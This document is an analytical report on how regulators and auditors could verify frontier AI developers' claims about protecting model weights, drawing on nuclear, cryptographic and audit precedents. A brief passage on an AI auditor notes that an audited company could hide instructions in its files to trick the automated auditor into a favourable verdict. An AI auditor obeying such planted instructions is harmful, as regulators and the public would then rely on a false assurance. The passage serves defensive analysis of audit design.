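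METR has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepts free access and credits. This distinction is reasonable because credits can't be used to pay salaries, and a nonprofit that had to buy them would be paying $400,000 to the company it was investigating. The conflict rules in Illinois and California don't obviously forbid the gift. Both states let an assessor accept ordinary payment that doesn't depend on the findings, so it would be strange if they banned free computing on the same terms.

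The credits still give OpenAI influence, because an investigator needs enough of them to finish. If a company can decide halfway through whether to provide another $100,000 of credits, it can limit how many logs the investigator reads without changing the report. A company could reduce this problem by committing in advance to a generous amount that it can't withdraw, and public money would reduce it further.

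The choice of model is the more unusual difficulty, because a model may overlook the same things as closely related models and, at worst, might describe their behaviour too favourably. Human auditors have rules about reviewing the work of friends and former colleagues, but neither Illinois nor California has an equivalent rule for models. There is no evidence that the model distorted METR's findings, but a reader can't rule it out from the result alone.

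Using a rival company's model would avoid relying on a related model, but it could mean sending OpenAI's confidential logs to a competitor. METR could instead have an openly available model read a sample of the same logs on a machine inside OpenAI, and have people read a smaller sample. If the models and the people all flagged the same events, the choice of model would matter much less.

The same problem would arise after a suspected theft of weights. The evidence would probably be spread over months of access logs, far too many for a small team to read, and the developer would own both the logs and one of the best tools for reading them.

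### What each level of assurance needs

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, sets out four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. These levels measure how much confidence an audit justifies, whereas RAND's Security Levels measure how strong the protection is, so a very thorough audit could justify great confidence that a company's security was poor.

AAL-1 is an audit of a particular system over a limited time, with roughly the access that developers already give to outside testers. At AAL-2 the auditor looks at the company more broadly, sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's own statements. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The upper levels move towards continuous verification, and an AAL-4 audit should remain reliable even if the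 company tries to deceive the auditor. Governments could use such an audit to check compliance with a treaty.

Auditors need more access as an audit becomes more demanding. Suppose a developer promises that nobody can copy its model weights without a second approval. For a limited audit, the developer could provide the policy, a month of approval records and a demonstration on one cluster. For a company-wide audit, the auditor would also need the storage bills, the contracts with cloud companies, and conversations with the engineers who move weights between sites. If the audit had to withstand deliberate deception, the auditor would need year-round evidence that the company couldn't edit, such as readings from the auditor's own equipment on the network.

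The Illinois audit falls around the lower two levels. It covers the whole company's compliance, but the auditor is guaranteed only "materials", most of which the developer will have written or selected. METR's position at Anthropic is closer to AAL-2, at least for the subjects METR studies. No arrangement at a frontier developer appears to come near AAL-4 for weight security.

### Should audits be mandatory?

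The best argument for mandatory audits is that the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. Anthropic and OpenAI have invited assessors in, but a company that has neglected security at a second cluster has a strong reason not to. A mandatory audit would also give the state a report on a company's security before a theft, whereas most other forms of oversight tend to begin after one.

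The industry is less opposed to mandatory outside assessment than it was. In 2024 Anthropic expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually but wanted to experiment with it first. By June 2026 it was asking for binding tests and audits. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported the Illinois bill, and OpenAI has endorsed a measure that would require outside reviews of AI companies' technology, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The companies may be right to support such requirements, but those that already pay for outside assessments also have a commercial reason to want their rivals to do the same.

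Cost is the weakest objection for companies of this size. If a thorough audit cost $5 million, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a developer that had just crossed the $500 million threshold, and 0.01 percent for one with $50 billion. Qualified auditors' time is much scarcer than money. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a law that required an audit of every large developer in the same year would make many of them compete for the same few specialists. Some would end up with auditors who could do little more than follow a checklist.

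False assurance is more worrying, because most people will take a headline that a developer "substantially complied" to mean that its models are secure. The FTC case showed that Facebook's assessor gave its privacy programme a good report after Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data. An audit that leads investors and officials to stop asking questions could do more harm than no audit. The remedy is for auditors to state what their reports cover. An Illinois auditor could add a sentence saying that the audit tested whether the company had followed its framework, not whether a thief could steal the weights.

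The best-supported concern is capture, in which assessors come to serve the companies they assess. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. It proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this kind of reform can work (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about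 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to check than weight security, because a second team can measure the same chimney a few weeks later. But the result is a good reason to doubt that rules about financial interests are enough if the developer still picks the auditor.

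Illinois's act already charges large frontier developers a share of the state's cost of administering it. Legislators could improve the system by extending that fee to cover the audits and letting the state appoint the auditors. Gujarat's random assignment would be harder to copy because Gujarat had many auditors to draw from. If only three firms could competently audit a frontier developer and one of them had advised it the year before, only two would be eligible.

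## Whether a claim can be tested without exposing the details

Whoever appoints an auditor, the auditor has to learn something about how the developer protects its weights. This gives developers an argument against any testing at all:

1. To test a security claim, someone has to know the defences.
2. Anyone who knows the defences becomes a target for spies.
3. An authority that collects this knowledge gives spies another place to steal it from.
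4. Testing a defence therefore weakens it.

Every step has some truth in it, but the argument mostly counts against careless testing.

### How much a tester has to know

Some tests need very little inside knowledge. To check whether an administrator can copy a file without a second approval, a tester needs an administrator's account and a dummy file. The tester doesn't have to know which software enforces the rule or where the real weights are.

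Testing a claim that a developer can resist a class of attacker requires revealing much more detail to the tester. If a team with no inside information fails to break in, the developer learns only that uninformed attackers would probably fail, but a foreign intelligence service may well have an informant. A tester also can't check a claim about every copy of the weights without a list of the copies, and that list would be useful to a thief.

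Testing the most important claims requires the most sensitive knowledge. A regulator can still limit the exposure by asking only for the information needed to test each claim.

### Spies do go after testers

Companies that test other organisations' security can be targets themselves. In December 2020 FireEye, the security company that discovered the SolarWinds operation, disclosed that hackers had stolen the tools it used to test customers' defences and had looked for information about its government customers.

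Some outsiders usually learn how a company protects itself before an auditor does. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. If 300 employees and suppliers already know how access to the weights works, adding six assessors increases the number of people who know by 2 percent.

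Counting the people with access understates the risk of adding an assessor, who may see the whole system when most employees know only their own part, and may hold several developers' secrets at once.

### The 2024 break-in at CISA

From 2007 to 2023, US chemical plants that held dangerous materials had to report them to the government, and the riskiest plants also had to describe their security. They filed the information through the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system most recently run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The files included assessments of each plant's weak points and descriptions of its existing and planned protections. An AI regulator that collected full descriptions of developers' defences would hold similar information.

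On January 23, 2024, a hacker broke into the system's remote-access device, made by Ivanti. Four days earlier, CISA had ordered federal agencies to deal with flaws in Ivanti's products, and it says it quickly followed its own order. The hacker installed a program for running commands remotely and used it several times over two days. In a letter to the affected companies, CISA (2024) said its investigation had found no sign that the hacker got beyond the device or took any data. It also said it had encrypted all the files.

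An earlier notice to Congress, which Senator Chuck Grassley (2025) attached to a letter asking CISA for more answers, was less reassuring. The Department of Homeland Security wrote in it that CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence", because the "antiquated" system gave it limited visibility. CISA had also found copies of the encryption keys in the same environment, though it believed the hacker couldn't have seen them. The system held personal details of 506,191 people whom companies had submitted for vetting.

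The break-in is good evidence that hackers can get into a regulator's files and that the regulator may be unable to tell what they took, but it isn't evidence that anyone stole a security plan, let alone used one to attack a plant.

CISA could also have reduced the risk by keeping less information. Congress had let the programme lapse in July 2023, but six months later the agency still held information that companies had submitted as far back as 2007. An AI regulator could delete each description after checking it, as EU law already requires the AI Office to do. It could check the most sensitive records without taking a copy.

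### Should a good defence survive disclosure?

Cryptographers have long tried to build defences that stay secure when outsiders know how they work, whereas the argument against testing assumes that this knowledge makes a defence much weaker. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist, wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system, as long as the key remains secret. AES, the cipher CISA used for the chemical files, follows this principle. Its design has been public for more than twenty years, so a hacker who took the encrypted files would have gained nothing from studying it, while the copies of the keys would have been far more useful.

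Kerckhoffs's principle works well for ciphers because the owner can quickly replace a key that leaks. A company can't move a data centre that quickly, or replace every administrator a spy has found to be in debt. Some protections also work only while they are secret. Anthropic has described plans to use fake model weights to catch intruders, and an intruder who knows which files are fake will avoid them.

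The principle is still a good argument against a developer refusing to explain its access rule to six vetted outsiders. A state intelligence service might learn the rule by recruiting one employee, so a rule that fails once those six understand it probably wouldn't have stopped that service.

Testing may do more good than disclosure does harm. Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance of having its model weights stolen this year, and describing its defences to a regulator raises that to 10.5 percent. If the test finds a forgotten copy of the weights and the developer deletes it, the chance falls to 8 percent. On these figures, testing makes the weights safer on average if it has more than a one-in-five chance of finding such a copy. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a developer that mentions only the added risk from disclosure leaves out the risk that testing could remove.

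### One claim, six methods

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that no single employee can copy the weights. The regulator could test this claim in at least six ways and could combine them.

| Method | What it can prove | What it can leak | Whom the regulator must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading records on site | The records on show describe a working two-person rule | Whatever the reader remembers | The developer, to show complete records |
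| Using cleared reviewers | The same, probably in more detail | The same, with a lower chance that a reader passes it on | The reviewers, their vetting and the developer's records |
| Full report for the regulator, summary for the public | Whatever the assessor established | The full report, if someone hacks the regulator | The assessor; the public must also trust the regulator |
| Pass-or-fail test | One account couldn't copy a dummy file by the routes tried | A little with each answer | The tester, and the developer's list of systems |
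| Cryptographic commitment | Nobody has changed a record since a given date | Almost nothing until the developer opens the record | Whoever wrote the record |
| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip loaded a particular program | Almost nothing | The chip maker, and anyone who can touch the machine |

### Reading without taking anything away

An official could read the access policy, the storage registry and a month of logs in a room at the developer's office, and leave without a copy. The regulator would then hold no logs that a hacker could steal. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests similar arrangements for auditors, such as laptops that the developer issues and monitors.

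The regulator would also have no logs to show a court. If the official remembers that the log showed a copy made with one approval and the developer denies it, the regulator needs a way to prove what the log contained. The developer could keep a sealed copy of everything the official read, as long as the official could later prove that nobody had altered it.

Vetting the people who see confidential details makes a leak less likely, though people with security clearances sometimes leak secrets, as Edward Snowden did. Vetting doesn't strengthen the evidence for the developer's claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "clean teams", a practice from company mergers in which the people who see confidential material take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest.

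Another option is to show each auditor only some of the details. One might examine the approval software and another the storage sites, so that neither could give a spy the full plan. This suits a claim about one control much better than a claim about every copy, because each auditor could approve their own part while a forgotten cluster, assigned to neither, went unexamined.

*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that export controls may also restrict which information foreign nationals can see. An American developer might therefore say that it can't legally show some of its defences to an expert appointed by the European Commission.

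### What nuclear plants reveal about mock attacks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has staged mock attacks on nuclear power plants since 1991. It tests each site every three years and publishes the results only in general terms. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* explains that inspectors first study the plant's security plan, earlier inspection reports and tabletop drills, then design an attack to probe potential weaknesses. Advisers from US Special Operations Command help them. One set of guards takes part in the exercise while another protects the plant.

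The inspectors therefore learn a great deal about the defences they test. The law keeps the details secret, but the public gets a count of the results. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 33 exercises in 2025, including those at one nuclear fuel facility. The NRC rated 30 as effective, one as marginal and two as ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the attackers reach some of the equipment, but the guards save enough of it to prevent a disaster. The details are in a separate, non-public document.

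The NRC reports its cybersecurity inspections in much the same way. It discloses that they produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025, but not what the inspectors found at a particular plant.

This is strong evidence that a regulator can test defences thoroughly without publishing a guide for attackers, but weaker evidence that the public learns enough. From 2018 to 2025 the NRC rated eight exercises as ineffective, and all eight led only to "Green" findings, which the NRC defines as having very low security significance. There may have been good reasons for these findings, such as an artificial feature of the exercise, but outsiders cannot check them.

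The public also has to trust that the mock attackers are good enough. Before the September 11 attacks, plant operators often included their own security officers in the attacking team. The NRC now sets training standards for the attackers and keeps them separate from the guards. But it plans to observe a single exercise run by the plant itself after 2028, which would give the company more influence over how hard the test is.

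An AI regulator could copy the two-level reporting, although a count of results would hide much less because there are so few developers. It could also make the attack more realistic than in nuclear exercises, which have to simulate explosions, because testers can actually break into a network and try to remove a dummy file the size of a model.

### How much a yes or no gives away

The regulator might ask for even less than a report. A tester who tries to get around the two-approval rule could tell the regulator only whether the attempt worked. Reporting a failed attempt reveals almost nothing. If the attempt succeeds, the regulator should tell no one else until the developer has fixed the problem, because an attacker could learn from the result that a way around the rule exists.

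Even short answers can reveal a lot of private information if an outsider asks enough questions. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) calculates a limit on how much such answers can reveal when an AI auditor examines private files and answers an outsider's questions. The auditor can answer only true, false, unsure or error. Each answer conveys at most two bits of information, so the answers to 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits.

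Eighty bits is far too little to reconstruct a model's weights or a 256-bit encryption key, but the facts a spy wants about a company's security are often short. Ten yes-or-no questions can pick out one building from about 1,000, so 40 questions could locate four copies of the weights. A regulator could prevent this by agreeing on the questions with the developer in advance, instead of letting the questioner choose each one based on the previous answer.

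### Committing to records now and opening them later

A cryptographic commitment would solve the problem of the official who left without a copy. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, its fingerprint. Changing one character in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the fingerprint.

Every evening, the developer could hash that day's access log and send the regulator only the hash. If the regulator later suspected that someone had copied the weights on March 12, it would ask for that day's log, hash it and compare the two hashes. A match would show that nobody had changed the log since the developer sent the hash. A developer that discovered the theft only in June couldn't rewrite the March logs to hide a missing approval.

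*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) notes that a hash hides a record only if the record is hard to guess. If a record is just a number from 0 to 100, anyone can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

A commitment can't show that the log was true or complete. An administrator could copy the weights through a system that keeps no log, and the committed records would remain intact. The developer could also refuse to open a record, but the regulator would know it had refused. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do.

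A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could in principle prove that every entry in a committed log has two different approvers' signatures, without naming the approvers. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) applies such proofs to compliance checks, for example to show that an approved model produced a given result from approved data. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers a similar problem, in which someone checks an AI system's assessment of whether an employee is fit for work without seeing the medical records it used.

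Zero-knowledge proofs need a statement that a computer can evaluate, such as "every entry in this log has two signatures." The broader claim that "no single employee can copy the weights" doesn't qualify, because the log may not cover every way of copying them. Imamura also considers these proofs impractical for heavy tasks such as building a large program, because the computation required grows with the complexity of what they prove.

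### Asking the chip

Hardware attestation can show which program a machine is running. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which isolates it from the rest of the computer and from the computer's owner. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key tied to the hardware. An outsider can then check the signature and compare the hash with that of the expected program.

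Suppose the developer says that it stores its weights only in encrypted form, and that a gatekeeper program in an enclave releases the decryption key after two approvals. An assessor who has read the gatekeeper's code can use attestation to confirm that the developer is running exactly that code, without visiting the data centre or learning where it is. But attestation wouldn't reveal an unencrypted copy on another cluster, or an employee who had obtained a second approver's login.

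If the gatekeeper's code is secret, an outsider can learn from the hash only that some program is running. Imamura proposes using two enclaves to solve this. One builds a program from the secret source code and signs the hashes of both. The other runs security checks on the same source code and signs the results. An outsider can then match the hashes to confirm, without seeing the code, that the running program came from the code that produced those results. The software that does the building and checking must itself be open to inspection, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle.

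Imamura tested only the checking half, by running a standard security scanner on Python scripts inside an Intel enclave. A frontier developer's access system would be much harder to check. The developer could also run many checks and show only the favourable results, so Imamura recommends that whoever relies on the results specify the checks.

Physical access is a bigger problem. Imamura cites an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys that current enclaves use to sign their reports. Someone with those keys can forge a report. A developer that owns its data centres has physical access and a reason to cheat, so Imamura suggests that a neutral third party, such as a cloud company, should host the machines. The obvious candidates aren't entirely neutral, since Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested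 in Anthropic.

*Frontier AI Auditing* reserves hardware attestation for its highest assurance level, AAL-4. In January 2026, it considered that level infeasible until late 2027 at the earliest. Even with attestation, auditors would make unannounced inspections, interview staff and destroy sample chips to look for tampering.

### An AI auditor that sees the files

Most recent work on confidential auditing has tested models or code, not the security of a whole company. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other load a model and a safety test into an enclave, which signs the result for a public registry. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a similar arrangement using enclaves on Nvidia chips, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

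Rowstron's AI auditor comes closer to what a security regulator needs because it can answer questions that require judgement. Rowstron, who works at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, tested it on the code behind 21 computer science papers. It spent about 20 to 85 minutes examining each set of code, and a second AI system turned its answers into verdicts. Whenever Rowstron gave the second system the wrong paper, it correctly concluded that the code didn't match.

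The system was less consistent on questions of quality, such as whether the code seemed complete. These answers shouldn't have depended on the paper, but 18 of 63 changed when Rowstron swapped it. Rowstron thinks these were borderline cases. Many security questions are borderline too, including whether a substitute for a standard control is good enough.

The test also left out much of the protection that would make the system confidential. Rowstron simulated the enclave because the computer's processor didn't support one, and the auditor sent material to Gemini for analysis. Gemini is made by Google, which competes with Anthropic and OpenAI. A small model could run entirely inside an enclave, but it would probably be a worse auditor.

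The company being audited supplies the files and has to send hashes of them all at the start, so it can't change one during the audit. It could still hide instructions in a file to trick the automated auditor into giving a good verdict. Rowstron argues that the signed record would preserve evidence of the trick, but that helps only if someone later looks for it. Like a human auditor, the system would also miss a cluster that the company had left out of its storage registry, and its verdict would still carry a genuine signature.

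### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Arms control inspectors have an even harder secrecy problem, because they need to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead without learning how to build one. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to do this without ever measuring the secret information.

The three researchers' earlier paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles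 in both. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't tell what it was because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets. If Alice rigs one pair, the chance that Bob leaves it for last is only one in ten.

With warheads, neutrons replace the marbles. Suppose a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons reach one spot on a detector, and the two sides have agreed on a total of 1,000. The warhead's owner secretly preloads that spot with 700 counts and fills in every other spot the same way. A genuine warhead then brings every spot to about 1,000, so the inspector sees a blank image. A fake that let 500 neutrons reach the first spot would bring its total to 1,200. The inspector decides at the last minute which detector to use with which warhead, so the owner can't prepare a special detector for a fake. Princeton University (2016) described a physical demonstration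 of the method, though not on a real warhead.

The method requires a warhead that inspectors already know is real. "You just need to know that one warhead is good," Glaser said in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013). Without one, the method shows only that the objects are identical. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories, that they could all be empty containers. They add that a failed test reveals part of what the owner loaded into the detector, and so part of the secret. Even a slight misalignment could make a test fail.

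The method doesn't carry over to a whole organisation, mainly because there is nothing to compare the organisation with. No frontier developer is known to be secure, and a comparison with one wouldn't prove much anyway, since two companies can have very different networks and be equally safe. A warhead also stays the same during the measurement and fits inside the apparatus, whereas a developer changes its systems every day and may have forgotten clusters, which are dangerous because nobody has presented them for inspection.

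The inspector's last-minute choice does carry over, and Marleau and colleagues consider it valuable whatever detector is used. A developer could commit to its storage registry and a year of access logs before the assessor chooses which sites, days and employees to examine. The developer then couldn't tidy up only the parts it expected the assessor to see. This wouldn't reveal a cluster missing from the registry, so the assessor would still need other evidence, such as storage bills, to find one.

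## Who is competent to judge resistance to state-level attackers

An assessor who can choose at the last minute which sites to examine still has to know which attacks to try there. A good commercial testing team can judge a claim about resisting criminal gangs, because it has roughly the same skills and numbers as the attackers. A claim about resisting a foreign intelligence service is much harder to judge, since the service may put a hundred specialists on one operation and use flaws that nobody else knows about.

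A fully competent judge of such a claim would have:

- knowledge of how states attack, some of which is classified;
- practical skill in breaking into networks;
- knowledge of how AI developers build their systems and move weights around them;
- legal access to those systems;
- no strong interest in a particular verdict.

Judging resistance to state-level attackers requires expertise in both intelligence operations and AI infrastructure. A former intelligence officer who has never seen an AI cluster might spend a month getting into the email server and never find the storage network that holds the model weights. An AI researcher would find that network but might not think of bribing the contractor who replaces its disks.

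The ratings below are rough, and for the intelligence agencies they rest more on reputation than on published evidence.

| Candidate | Knows how states attack | Can test networks | Knows developers' systems | Access | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's two offices | Some | Little | Little | Subpoenas and lawsuits | The state's economy depends on the industry |
| New York's AI office | Some | Unproven | Unproven | Mostly filings | None obvious |
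| EU AI Office | Little | Through hired experts | Some | Legal power over models | The EU wants its own AI industry |
| US center for AI standards | Some | Mostly tests models | Good on models | Voluntary | Closeness to the White House |
| NSA | Very strong | Very strong | Unclear | Voluntary | It attacks computers too |
| CISA | Strong | Strong | Unclear | By invitation | None obvious |
| UK AI Security Institute | Some | Mostly tests models | Good on models | Voluntary | It needs developers' goodwill |
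| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Very strong | Strong | Unclear | Voluntary | Its parent agency attacks computers |
| Security firms | Strong | Strong | Varies | By contract | The developer pays |
| Accounting firms | Little | Some | Little | By contract | The developer pays |
| AI evaluators | Little | Little | Strong | By agreement | They need continued access |

### California and New York

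California has planned for very few people to work on SB 53. The Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the governor's proposal for 2026–27 as two posts and $618,000 at the Office of Emergency Services, and eight posts and $2.2 million for the Attorney General's department. The two posts were for setting up ways to receive incident reports and confidential risk summaries. RAND's SL4 is meant to stop standard state operations, each of which involves about fifty times as many people as those two posts.

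The Office of Emergency Services knows something about hackers because it oversees the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center and its threat assessment system. The Attorney General has a cybercrime section and lawyers who can compare a promise with a company's records. These skills are enough to prove that a developer broke a specific promise, once somebody has a reason to investigate. The advocacy group ARI's paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The state's case against OpenAI did begin with an incident that the victim had made public.

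California may soon need more expertise. In November its Government Operations Agency recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The agency's four outside advisers were a former White House chief digital officer and three professors who work on AI's governance and social effects. They were well suited to designing oversight, but someone else would have to work out what the baseline should require to protect against foreign spies.

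New York's office has no track record yet. It can draw on the Department of Financial Services' cybersecurity division, created in 2019. Most of that department's published cases involve criminals who got in through phishing or through accounts that lacked multi-factor authentication, so its examiners have had more practice with basic security failures than with attacks by intelligence services.

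### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has much stronger legal powers than the two states, but too few people to use them fully. Christoph describes the unit that supervises the most capable models as small, and the pool of qualified outside evaluators who could help it as even smaller. He cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. This supervision would also compete with other work for the Office's attention, since the Office now enforces rules on AI products whose provider also made the underlying model, and on AI built into the largest online platforms.

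The Office can get scientific advice from a panel of 60 independent experts, which held its first meeting this summer. The European Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the Office's lead scientific adviser. Abate's field includes formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system behaves as intended. His expertise would help the Office judge a claim about the program that enforces two approvals, but it would be less help in judging whether a foreign intelligence service could recruit both approvers.

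The Office would probably have to appoint outside specialists to test networks, but its conflict-of-interest rules count against the firms that know developers' networks best.

The EU also has no equivalent of the NSA. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so the Office would have to ask a national agency for help and couldn't insist on seeing secret intelligence.

### The US center for AI standards

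The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). RAND estimated that a state might spend $10 million on a single SL4 operation.

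Congress has discussed giving the center more resources. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year, an amount the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called "insufficient". Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. The cap could matter as much as the money, because few people can imitate a foreign intelligence service.

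The center has also lost its leaders. The government hired and fired one director within days in April. The next resigned after three months, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), and the head of the center's parent institute has run it since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The center has stopped publishing its research. An unpublished assessment can still be good, but outsiders cannot check the center's skill or notice if officials soften a finding.

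### The agencies that deal with foreign hackers

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the US government's most sensitive systems. It is taking a key role in a voluntary federal programme for testing AI models. It wants access to all of them, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

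All of this concerns what models can do. Testing whether a model can break encryption doesn't show whether a spy could copy that model from the developer's servers. VandeHei also reports a fear among the same officials that China could steal the developers' work on the mathematics behind encryption, work that the companies protect themselves.

The agencies also follow attempts to copy American models by other means. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend 2026) describes a September warning from the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, that Chinese companies were using distillation, or training one model on another's answers. The warning is evidence that the agencies know who wants the models. It is weaker evidence that they can judge how well a developer guards them, because distillation doesn't require stealing the weights.

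VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency able to attack-test the top models. CISA can do similar work on networks. In 2023 its testers imitated a state-backed group and, with permission from a few officials at a civilian federal agency, broke into that agency through a known flaw it hadn't patched. The agency's defenders failed to catch them for about five months. CISA published the lessons without naming the agency. But CISA can test a private company this way only by invitation, and it lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

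Britain divides the work between two bodies. The AI Security Institute has specialists in frontier models, and its work includes measuring how well those models attack simulated networks. The National Cyber Security Centre knows far more about real attackers because it belongs to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Together they may have the best mix of skills of any government, but neither can compel an American developer to open its network.

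### Private assessors

Security firms learn how states attack by investigating their break-ins. FireEye uncovered the SolarWinds operation that way, and many firms employ former intelligence officers. But AI developers now own some of the best private-sector expertise. In 2022 Google bought Mandiant, the business that investigated break-ins for FireEye, and Microsoft runs a large team that tracks state-backed groups. OpenAI would have good reason to refuse an inspection by Google because the two are competitors.

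Some accounting firms employ security testers, but their usual reports rarely cover which attackers a company's controls would stop. AI evaluators such as METR know the developers' technology better, but most specialise in how models behave rather than security.

### Reviews of developers' security so far

There appears to be no public account of the NSA or any other body in the table judging whether a frontier developer could stop a leading state from stealing its weights, though a secret review may have taken place.

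Some developers have hired testers. In March 2025 OpenAI announced that the security firm SpecterOps was staging realistic attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. Outsiders don't know what the testers found or how large their team was.

The most revealing public security review of a company that develops frontier AI examined a breach of Microsoft's email service. In 2023 a Chinese state-backed group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials and private experts, investigated and reported in April 2024 that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and that the intrusion had been preventable.

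The board's members also knew enough about state attackers to notice that one of Microsoft's claims was wrong. Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key, later realised that it had no evidence for part of it, and corrected the text only after the board had asked about it repeatedly. The board had no subpoena power, so it relied on Microsoft's cooperation.

This is encouraging evidence that a mixed panel can judge a large technology company. But the board was investigating a known break-in, which the State Department had noticed in its own logs. It didn't have to decide whether a system with no visible break-in was secure. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

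### Can only an attacker judge the defence?

People in security sometimes argue that only those who could carry out a state-level attack can judge a defence against one. Their premises are that judging the defence takes knowledge of what a state could do, and that only states have this knowledge.

The first premise is true when evaluators approve a defence, but mostly false when they reject one, because finding a single way in is enough to refute a claim of resistance. If ten commercial testers can steal a dummy file, a hundred government specialists almost certainly can too.

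Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Of 100 developers, 10 could stop an attack by a leading state service. A commercial team tests all 100 and breaks into none of those 10 and 40 percent of the other 90.

| Testing team | Weak developers it catches | Developers that pass | Share of those that are really strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, breaks into 40 percent of the weak ones | 36 | 64 | 16 percent |
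| State-grade, breaks into 90 percent of the weak ones | 81 | 19 | 53 percent |

Every "fail" from the commercial team is correct, so a regulator can act on it. A "pass" is weak evidence that a developer is strong, and even a pass from the much better team is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The result depends heavily on how many developers were already strong, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

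The second premise is also too strong. Security firms, academics and leaked documents have revealed a lot about how state attackers operate. But this knowledge is biased, because outsiders study the operations that somebody caught. They are least likely to know about techniques that have never been caught, which are the ones a judge of SL5 would most need to know.

An assessor can also judge some defences without predicting the attack. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, and a physical device limits data leaving the building's network to one gigabyte a day. Copying all the weights through that device would take 1,000 days, however skilled the attackers are. An electrical engineer could check the device. The engineer would still need advice on other ways the data might get out, such as on a disk in someone's bag, but would have far fewer possibilities to consider.

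Being good at attack doesn't guarantee good judgement about defence. The CIA's hackers worked for years alongside weaknesses that they would have recognised in someone else's network. In 2016 a CIA employee stole a large collection of the agency's hacking tools. An internal review called the unit's security "woefully lax" and found that the agency learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it the following year.

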